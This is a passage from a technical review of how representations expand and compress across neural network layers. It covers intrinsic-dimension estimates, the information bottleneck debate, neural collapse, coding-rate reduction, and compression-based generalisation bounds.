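| Family | Width | Peak estimate, TwoNN | Peak estimate, maximum likelihood |
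|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 → 1,600 | 19.2 → 20.2 | 23.1 → 27.0 |
| OPT | 768 → 2,048 | 19.5 → 20.9 | 25.0 → 29.1 |
| Pythia | 768 → 2,048 | 21.7 → 22.1 | 27.0 → 29.8 |

The width more than doubled in each family, while the TwoNN peak rose by 2 to 7% and the maximum-likelihood peak by 10 to 17%. But these estimates come from only about 1,800 vectors per layer, one for every token in the sampled passages. A token's nearest neighbour may be another token from the same passage, which can't happen with only the last token of each passage. The models are also smaller than those of Cheng and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

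### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer object that a rise in intrinsic dimension is mathematically impossible in nearly all of these networks, because they are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a constant factor L. Linear layers, convolutions, the common activation functions, residual connections and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any sequence of them.

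The proof defines dimension by how quickly the probability inside a ball falls as the ball shrinks. In d dimensions, a small ball of radius r around an input x contains a probability of roughly r^d. A layer f with Lipschitz constant L moves every input in that ball to within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as much probability. As r shrinks, the probability around f(x) can't fall faster than r^d, so the dimension there is at most d. The factor L doesn't matter because multiplying the radius by a constant doesn't change the exponent.

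ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the factor of 1.16 that Recanatesi and colleagues measured can't be a real increase in dimension.

Standard attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, but it is on bounded ones. Top-k routing, as in mixture-of-experts layers, is another exception, because it can send two almost identical vectors to different experts. This can split the data into pieces, but no piece gains a dimension if there are finitely many experts and each is Lipschitz.

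By the strict definition, the set of all possible text prompts has dimension zero. Each prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all prompts could be put in a numbered list, and any set of points that can be listed this way has dimension zero. The same is true of the corresponding activations in every layer, so by this definition every positive estimate for a language model is wrong, including those for layers where the curve falls. Schulte and Rügamer argue that images are different, since one picture can change smoothly into another.

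Researchers already knew that the estimators underestimate high dimensions, and often treated the estimates as lower bounds. The estimates are too low because the method assumes that neighbours are close. Of 5,000 random points in a two-dimensional disc, the nearest to the centre is typically about 1% of the radius away. In a 50-dimensional ball it is about 84% of the radius away, so the "neighbourhood" extends most of the way to the surface. When Schulte and Rügamer sampled 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, the error grew sharply with the dimension.

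These lower bounds aren't reliable for comparing layers, because their error isn't consistent. The estimates rise between layers where the true value cannot, so they can get even the direction of change wrong. Analysing each category of image separately, in case their dimensions differed, didn't remove the rise.

### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in the distances between last-token vectors from Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the TwoNN formula estimates a dimension of 10.5 at that point. Adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate to 20.5.

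The width of the stream can't explain the rise in the estimates, since it is 4,096 in every layer. The average angle between the vectors also changed little. The vectors got longer, and their lengths closely followed the neighbour distances, but length alone can't explain the rise either, because doubling the length of every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged. In convolutional image networks, the vectors tended to get shorter while the estimates rose.

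The spread of variance over linear directions is a better candidate. Schulte and Rügamer calculated the logarithm of the effective rank, which is an entropy. It rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and its curve closely resembled that of the intrinsic-dimension estimates. They found a similar match in convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The two can be related. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 100 units long and 0.001 wide, neighbours are typically about 0.1 apart, so the strip looks like a line, and both TwoNN and the participation ratio give about 1. A linear layer that stretches the width to 100 turns the strip into a square, and both measures rise to about 2. The strip's true intrinsic dimension was already 2, and the layer only made its width large enough to affect the distances between neighbours.

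For normally distributed points, the variance of the squared distance between two random points, divided by the square of its average, is exactly 2/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. At a participation ratio of 10, squared distances typically differ from their average by 45%, and at 100 by 14%. Spreading the variance over more directions makes distances more alike, so a nearest-neighbour estimator gives a higher dimension.

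Schulte and Rügamer present this as an interpretation, based on the resemblance between the curves. It fits comparisons across layers better than comparisons across widths. In the models that Lee and colleagues compared, linear dimension grew with width but nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension did not. This may be because distances depend mostly on the strongest directions, whereas the measure of linear dimension also counts many weak ones.

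### What the earlier findings still show

The shape of the curves is well established, but the size of the peak is much less certain. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, accept the theorem and still find a rise and fall in four image classifiers with three different estimators. Their own method compares the data with simulated samples of every dimension up to 400, matching both the distances to neighbours and the angles between them. For the same activations, their estimates at the peak were between 17 and 37 when they matched both the average and the spread of the angles, but between 115 and 248 when they matched only the spread.

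A test on data of known dimension suggests that the lower figures may be far too low. For points of true dimension 70 whose vectors varied in length, the first version gave 22.8 and the second gave 66.7. With the variation in length removed, the first version gave 71.9. The true dimension for the networks is unknown, but even 248 is less than 1% of the width of their intermediate layers, which have at least 50,000 units.

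Cheng and colleagues' probe results also stand, because a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension. The theorem doesn't affect the comparisons with shuffled text and earlier training stages either, which show that the change in geometry depends on what the model has learned. But it rules out the claim that early layers create new degrees of freedom, and it removes the basis for describing a layer's activations as a surface with about 20 coordinates.

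The doubling experiment of Recanatesi and colleagues shows only that doubling the width had little effect on the distances between neighbours. They had set aside linear methods because these give much higher estimates of dimension than nearest-neighbour methods, but a readout depends on linear directions. A network can use extra units to move a few points in a new direction, as the three-point network does, without changing the estimated intrinsic dimension much.

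### Compression within a prompt

Other studies report the opposite pattern, with language models' representations most compressed in the middle layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with other kinds of language model and linked the quality of their intermediate layers to entropy, geometry and resistance to small changes in the input. They argue that the middle layers, where entropy is low, produce the most useful representations.

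Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured the same fall and recovery but dispute that the compressed layers are the best. They used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the original but had a different meaning. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. When they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, the pass rate dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. When they used only the last token's vector, the pass rate usually levelled off or improved slowly over the same layers.

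They also tested how well a linear probe could identify each token from its vector, and found that it was least accurate in the middle of the network. Layers between 40% and 60% of the way through also performed poorly on tasks such as text classification and retrieval, so some information about the wording had been lost before the meaning was well organised. Later layers, where entropy was rising again, performed best on these tasks.

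Most of the conflict with the rise-and-fall curves comes from which vectors each study compared:

| Study | Vectors compared | Measure | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of different passages | Neighbour distances | High |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens of different prompts | Neighbour distances and entropy | High, after an early rise |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds* | All tokens from many passages | Neighbour distances | High |
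| Rizwan and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Entropy | Low |

Suppose that in some layer every token of a prompt has the same vector, and that the vectors of 100 different prompts are perpendicular and equally long. The layer is then as compressed as possible when measured within a prompt, where the tokens span a single direction, but as spread out as possible when measured across the 100 prompts, where the centred last-token vectors have an effective rank of 99.

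Real models show a milder version of this. Schulte and Rügamer found that the similarity between last-token vectors from different prompts hardly changed across most of Llama's layers, and they cite a 2025 study in which vectors from the same prompt became more similar. The choice of vectors seems to matter more than the choice of measure, because entropy and the neighbour-based estimates follow the same curve when both use last tokens. Similarly, Bereska and colleagues found that their entropy-based count of sparse-autoencoder features peaked in early layers of a small Pythia model and then declined.

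The results also depend on the model. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports sharp changes in the middle layers of Pythia but more stable values in Mamba, which passes information between tokens without attention. Rizwan and colleagues tested a model in which every token can attend to the whole text, including later tokens. Its entropy stayed roughly constant across layers, but its performance still dipped in the middle, so low entropy is not necessary for the dip.

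The choice of vectors doesn't explain every disagreement. In four of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the main peak covers roughly the layers from 20% to 60% of the way through, including the region where Rizwan and colleagues found meaning poorly represented. A layer could pass a probe for two swapped words but fail the test with paraphrases, because the probe needs only some usable trace of the error in the vector, while the paraphrase test needs distances between whole sentences to reflect their meaning. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip on some classification tasks that, like the probe, used trained classifiers.

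## How does expansion fit with the view that learning is compression?

People who describe learning as compression can mean that a network discards information about its input, draws the examples of each class closer together, has weights with a short description, or makes predictions that let the data be stored in fewer bits. Widening a hidden layer affects each of these differently.

### A wider layer adds no information

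Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an input X that takes each value with probability p, the entropy H(X) is the average of −log₂ p. The mutual information between X and a layer T is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. Each layer of an ordinary network computes its activations from the previous layer alone, so no layer can know more about the input or the label Y than the layer before it:

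H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds whatever the widths of the layers. If the inputs −1, 0 and 1 in the three-point example are equally likely, the network carries these amounts:

| Stage | Information about the input | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Two ReLU units | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
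| Output, the absolute value of x minus 1/2 | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

The expansion leaves both amounts unchanged and only puts the information in a form that a readout can use. The readout then discards the sign of x, which carries 0.67 bits unrelated to the class. This small network therefore expands its input and then compresses it, and the two steps do not conflict.

### The information bottleneck

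The best-known theory of learning as compression is the information bottleneck. It looks for a representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets the value of information about the label relative to the cost of information about the input. In the example, the raw input and the ReLU layer both score 1.58 − 0.92β, while the output scores 0.92 − 0.92β. The output is always better, because it drops the irrelevant sign. But the objective can't tell the raw input from the ReLU layer, although only one of them lets a readout separate the classes. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, so it ignores the main thing that expansion changes.

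In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested whether ordinary training approaches this optimum. Their networks had 12 binary inputs, so there were 4,096 possible input patterns. The units used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin the output fell into for each input pattern.

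During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining passes, up to about 10,000, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the randomness of training on small batches, and believed it largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

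They also concluded that "adding extra width does not help." Their experiments didn't test expansion, since the hidden layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and the widest was only as wide as the input. The 12-unit layer lost no information, which they took as a sign that one-to-one layers don't help learning. But the ReLU layer in the three-point example is also one-to-one, and the problem can't be solved without it.

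### How the measurement produced compression

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same compression phase. The phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU.

A single unit that computes tanh(wx) shows why. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution. As the weight w grows from zero, the activations spread over more of the 30 bins, and the measured information rises. When w reaches 100, about 99% of activations land in the two outermost bins, and the measured information has fallen to little more than 1 bit. With ReLU, half the activations are zero, but the rest keep spreading out as w grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

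Saxe and colleagues then tested the rest of the theory. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every training step used the whole data set, so random batches were not the cause. Tanh networks trained on less data compressed while overfitting, and ReLU networks generalised well without compressing. One comparison included a modest expansion, from the 784 pixels of MNIST to 1,024 hidden units, followed by much narrower layers. Again the tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, which used S-shaped activation functions.

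They did find that networks can lose information about irrelevant inputs, a kind of compression that makes sense for any network. In a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones. The total information about the input did not fall.

A more basic problem is that the true mutual information cannot fall in the networks Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that even a narrow layer of tanh units gives different activations to different inputs for practically every choice of weights. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, every layer therefore has exactly 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. For continuous inputs, the value is infinite. The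 measured changes came from binning, which treats nearby activations as identical.

Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate instead measures how tightly the activations cluster. They added a little random noise to every unit, which makes the true mutual information finite, and found that this information fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. This clustering was not necessary for good results. A version of the tanh network with nearly perpendicular weight vectors reached 98% accuracy with almost no compression, compared with 97% for the version that compressed.

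Binning is especially unsuitable for wide layers, which can appear uncompressed simply because they are wide. With 30 bins per unit, a layer of 2 units has 900 cells, but a layer of 12 has about 5 × 10¹⁷, far more than the 4,096 patterns. Goldfeld and colleagues found that in a 128-unit layer of an image classifier, even two bins per unit put nearly all of 10,000 images in separate cells. The measure could not detect compression in the layer as a whole, although distances between the activations showed clear clustering.

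ReLU layers are different because they can lose information completely. Widening a ReLU layer works against compression in the literal sense, because a wide enough layer can keep every input distinct.

### Classifying images without discarding anything

If good classification required hidden layers to discard information, invertible networks would do badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that keeps everything until its final step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

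a′ = b, b′ = a + F(b)

where F can be any small network. To reverse the block, set b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(a′). F itself doesn't have to be invertible. Between some blocks, the network also rearranges numbers from neighbouring positions into extra channels, which loses nothing.

| Network | Error on ImageNet | Parameters | Invertible before the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 26 million | no |
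| i-RevNet, widened input | 24.7% | 181 million | yes |
| i-RevNet, constant width | 26.7% | 29 million | yes |

The first version adds zeros to its input, widening it from 150,528 numbers to about 301,000, and performs as well as an ordinary network. The second has nearly the same number of parameters as ResNet-50 and does slightly worse. The two versions differ in depth and total size, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of expansion. But both show that a network can classify photographs well without losing information in its hidden layers.

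The constant-width network still brought images of the same class closer together. A linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier both became more accurate from layer to layer. At the last layer, about 200 directions were enough to separate 100 classes almost as well as the full set. The network had moved the irrelevant differences between images into directions with little variance, without erasing them. (The final step, which averages over positions and maps the result to 1,000 class scores, does erase them.)

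### The dispute in 2026

Later studies have not settled how often a compression phase occurs. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the bins to the activations and found compression even without saturating units. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes that networks can generalise well without clear compression and can also compress while generalising badly.

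Research on language models has revived the argument. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed three sizes of the OLMo2 model through training. They scaled each activation vector to length 1, assigned shares of it to random reference points according to its direction, and calculated entropies from those shares. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the input tokens rose and then slowly fell. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this information also rose, but the model didn't compress it meaningfully afterwards.

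They also compared 47 finished models. Models with a higher ratio of information about the next token to information about the current one tended to do better on six benchmarks (correlation 0.52). Information about the next token alone had almost no correlation with performance (0.08).

Yet a theorem suggests that these models strictly lose no information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer language model with a smooth activation function such as GELU almost surely gives every possible prompt a different last-token vector. Training by gradient descent from a random start preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from the vectors of all the tokens in a layer.

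Both results can be true because they concern different quantities. In the theorem, any difference between vectors counts, however small, whereas Conklin and colleagues measure how strongly a vector's direction depends on the last few tokens, and in most of their results on just one token. That dependence can weaken because the surrounding text influences the vector more, even if the model loses no information. Their finding that context accounts for a larger share of the information in better models fits this explanation. The forgetting they describe may be largely a change in which differences between vectors are large.

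### Classes that shrink to points

If these experiments mostly detected clustering, it makes sense to measure clustering directly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied classifiers that kept training after they had fitted every example. In the last hidden layer, each class shrank towards a single point. These points moved to equal distances from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. The researchers named this neural collapse.

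After a complete collapse with ten classes, the centred activations span only nine dimensions, however wide the layer is. The layer must still be wide enough to space the classes equally, and the width needed depends on the number of classes rather than the width of the input. A thousand equally spaced points need 999 dimensions, so a last hidden layer of 512 units can't reach this arrangement for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

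A common measure of collapse adds the variances of two classes, divides by the squared distance between their means, and averages over pairs. With two classes it is

NC = (V₁ + V₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where each V is the average squared distance from the class mean μ. In the three-point example, both classes have a mean of 0 in the raw input, so NC is infinite. The ReLU layer moves the means apart and brings NC down to 0.5. The output, which gives −1 and 1 the same value, brings it to 0. The expansion makes the later collapse possible, because no weighted sum of the raw input can separate the means.

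Neural collapse is weak evidence that compression causes generalisation, though. Researchers observe it on training examples, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on these examples coincides with worse performance on new ones. A network that has memorised wrong labels can also map all the examples that share a label to a single point.

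Tight clusters don't reliably go with low information about the input either. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) trained around 500 image and text classifiers whose built-in noise keeps mutual information finite. In one group, mutual information had a correlation of −0.75 with NC, which is higher when clusters are looser, so networks with less information about the input tended to have looser clusters. In the other group, the correlation was −0.46 overall, but its sign changed with the training settings.

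Adilova and colleagues explain that a layer can have low mutual information because its clusters are tight or because its noise is strong. Strong noise hides the input but also scatters each class. They warn against using mutual information and cluster tightness as substitutes for each other, or treating either by itself as a sign of generalisation.

### Spreading the whole and compressing the parts

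Coding-rate reduction combines expansion and compression in one objective. Yu, Chan and colleagues proposed it in 2020 under the name maximal coding rate reduction, or MCR². It starts from an estimate of how much information it takes to store a set of d-dimensional vectors with an average squared error of ε²:

R = ½ [ln(1 + dλ₁/ε²) + ln(1 + dλ₂/ε²) + …]

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the average squared lengths of the vectors along perpendicular directions, calculated without subtracting the mean. R grows when the vectors spread over more directions. The objective is to maximise R for the whole data set minus the average R of the separate classes, weighted by class size. The vectors have a fixed length because the network could otherwise raise the score just by making them longer.

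For example, suppose a dataset has two equally large classes of vectors of length 1 in a plane, and ε² = 0.5, so d/ε² = 2/0.5 = 4. If all the vectors lie on one line, λ₁ is 1, λ₂ is 0, and R is (ln 5)/2. If they are split evenly between two perpendicular directions, λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1/2, and R is (ln 3 + ln 3)/2 = ln 3.

| Arrangement | R for the whole | R for each class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
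| Both classes on the same line | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Each class spread evenly over the plane | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Classes on perpendicular lines | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The score is positive only when the data as a whole occupy more directions than each class does. Compressing all the data onto one line therefore gives a score of zero, as does spreading all of it out.

The objective also makes use of extra width. In four dimensions with the same ε², two classes on perpendicular lines score 0.51. If each class fills a plane perpendicular to the other's, the score rises to 0.59. Shrinking each class to a single point also gives 0.51. Unlike neural collapse, this objective can therefore favour keeping some variation within each class if the layer has room to keep the classes apart. Ten classes with 20 directions each would need a layer of at least 200 units.

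*Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) derives MCR² from the information bottleneck by adding an auxiliary function and letting β go to infinity. But the two still differ in practice. In the plane example, rotating one class from the shared line to a perpendicular one raises the MCR² score because a readout can then separate the classes more easily, whereas mutual information changes only if vectors from different inputs coincide.

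### Training in 750 dimensions

A network can also be compressible in its weights, whatever happens to its activations. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how many numbers training really has to adjust. They wrote all the weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of k numbers. Training changes only z, so the weights can move in just k directions. The researchers increased k until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of an ordinary one.

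The idea is easiest to see in their artificial example with 1,000 weights, where the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. A solution has to meet these ten conditions, which leaves 990 directions in which the weights can change and still meet them. Ten random directions are enough to reach a solution, but nine are almost never enough.

An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units each has 199,210 parameters, but training succeeded when limited to about 750 dimensions. Li and colleagues also tried 20 networks with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units. The largest had 24.1 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the number of dimensions needed for training varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every added parameter therefore enlarged the set of solutions rather than adding a condition that solutions had to meet. This may help explain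 why large networks are easier to train, since their solutions take up more of the space.

Li and colleagues call this number the intrinsic dimension, but it describes the training problem, not the surface on which the data lie, and it depends on the 90% threshold. Matching the ordinary network's full accuracy sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as there were parameters. The result shows that extra width can leave the training problem equally simple, but none of the 20 networks had an expansion ratio above 1. Their widest hidden layers had 400 units for 784 input pixels, so the result may not hold for layers wider than the input.

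### From short descriptions to generalisation bounds

A short description limits how badly a network can overfit. Take one network chosen before anyone sees the n training examples. The chance that its training error is lower than its true error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). There are 2^b networks with descriptions of b bits, so the chance that any of them is so misleading is at most 2^b exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

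t = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every such network is at most its training error plus t.

If the random values of θ₀ and P are fixed in advance, the 750 numbers in z are enough to describe the MNIST network. At 32 bits each, they take 24,000 bits. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, t is 0.37, or 37 percentage points. If 8 bits per number were enough, t would be 19 points. Both bounds are loose, as the network's error on new images was only about 10%. But describing all 199,210 parameters at 32 bits each gives t = 6.1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

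The formula doesn't include the number of hidden units, so a wide network gets the same guarantee as a narrow one if both can be described in the same number of bits. Compressing the weights is therefore compatible with expanding the layers.

This guarantee covers only a network trained within the 750 dimensions. An ordinary trained network f has no such description, so theorists look for a smaller network g that gives nearly the same outputs. In typical bounds, which Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, summarise, the expected loss of g is at most

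training loss of f + difference between f and g on the training examples + complexity of the smaller class

Such a bound does not apply directly to f, the network people actually use, because the two networks could agree on the training examples and differ on new inputs. Suzuki and colleagues therefore bound the difference on new inputs too. They consider only differences that are already small, which form a much less complex set than all the functions that f could compute.

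The benefit for wide networks depends on how quickly the singular values of the weight matrices fall. If they fall fast enough, a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and a smaller network can approximate the wide one. Other things being equal, quadrupling the width then doubles the bound of Suzuki and colleagues, while a bound based on counting parameters quadruples. The bound grows more slowly still if the eigenvalues of the activation covariance also fall quickly, as they do when a layer has many weak directions. Because the bound still grows with width, it can't explain why test error sometimes improves as networks get wider, as in the second fall of double descent.

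### Wider models and shorter data

A predictive model can be used to compress data. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, a lossless compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. Lower loss therefore means a smaller file, although a fair comparison must also count the bits needed to store the model. The minimum description length principle says to choose the model for which the total size of the file and the model is smallest.

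By this standard, expansion can improve compression. In the Hierarchical Residuals experiments, doubling the width of the connecting stream lowered the loss by 0.027, which saves about 0.039 bits per token. The wider model has 5.9 million more parameters, which take up about 94 million bits at 16 bits each. On 50 billion tokens of similar text, it would save about 1.9 billion bits, roughly 20 times the number needed to store the extra parameters. The combined size of the model and the compressed text is smaller with the wider model for any text longer than about 2.4 billion tokens.
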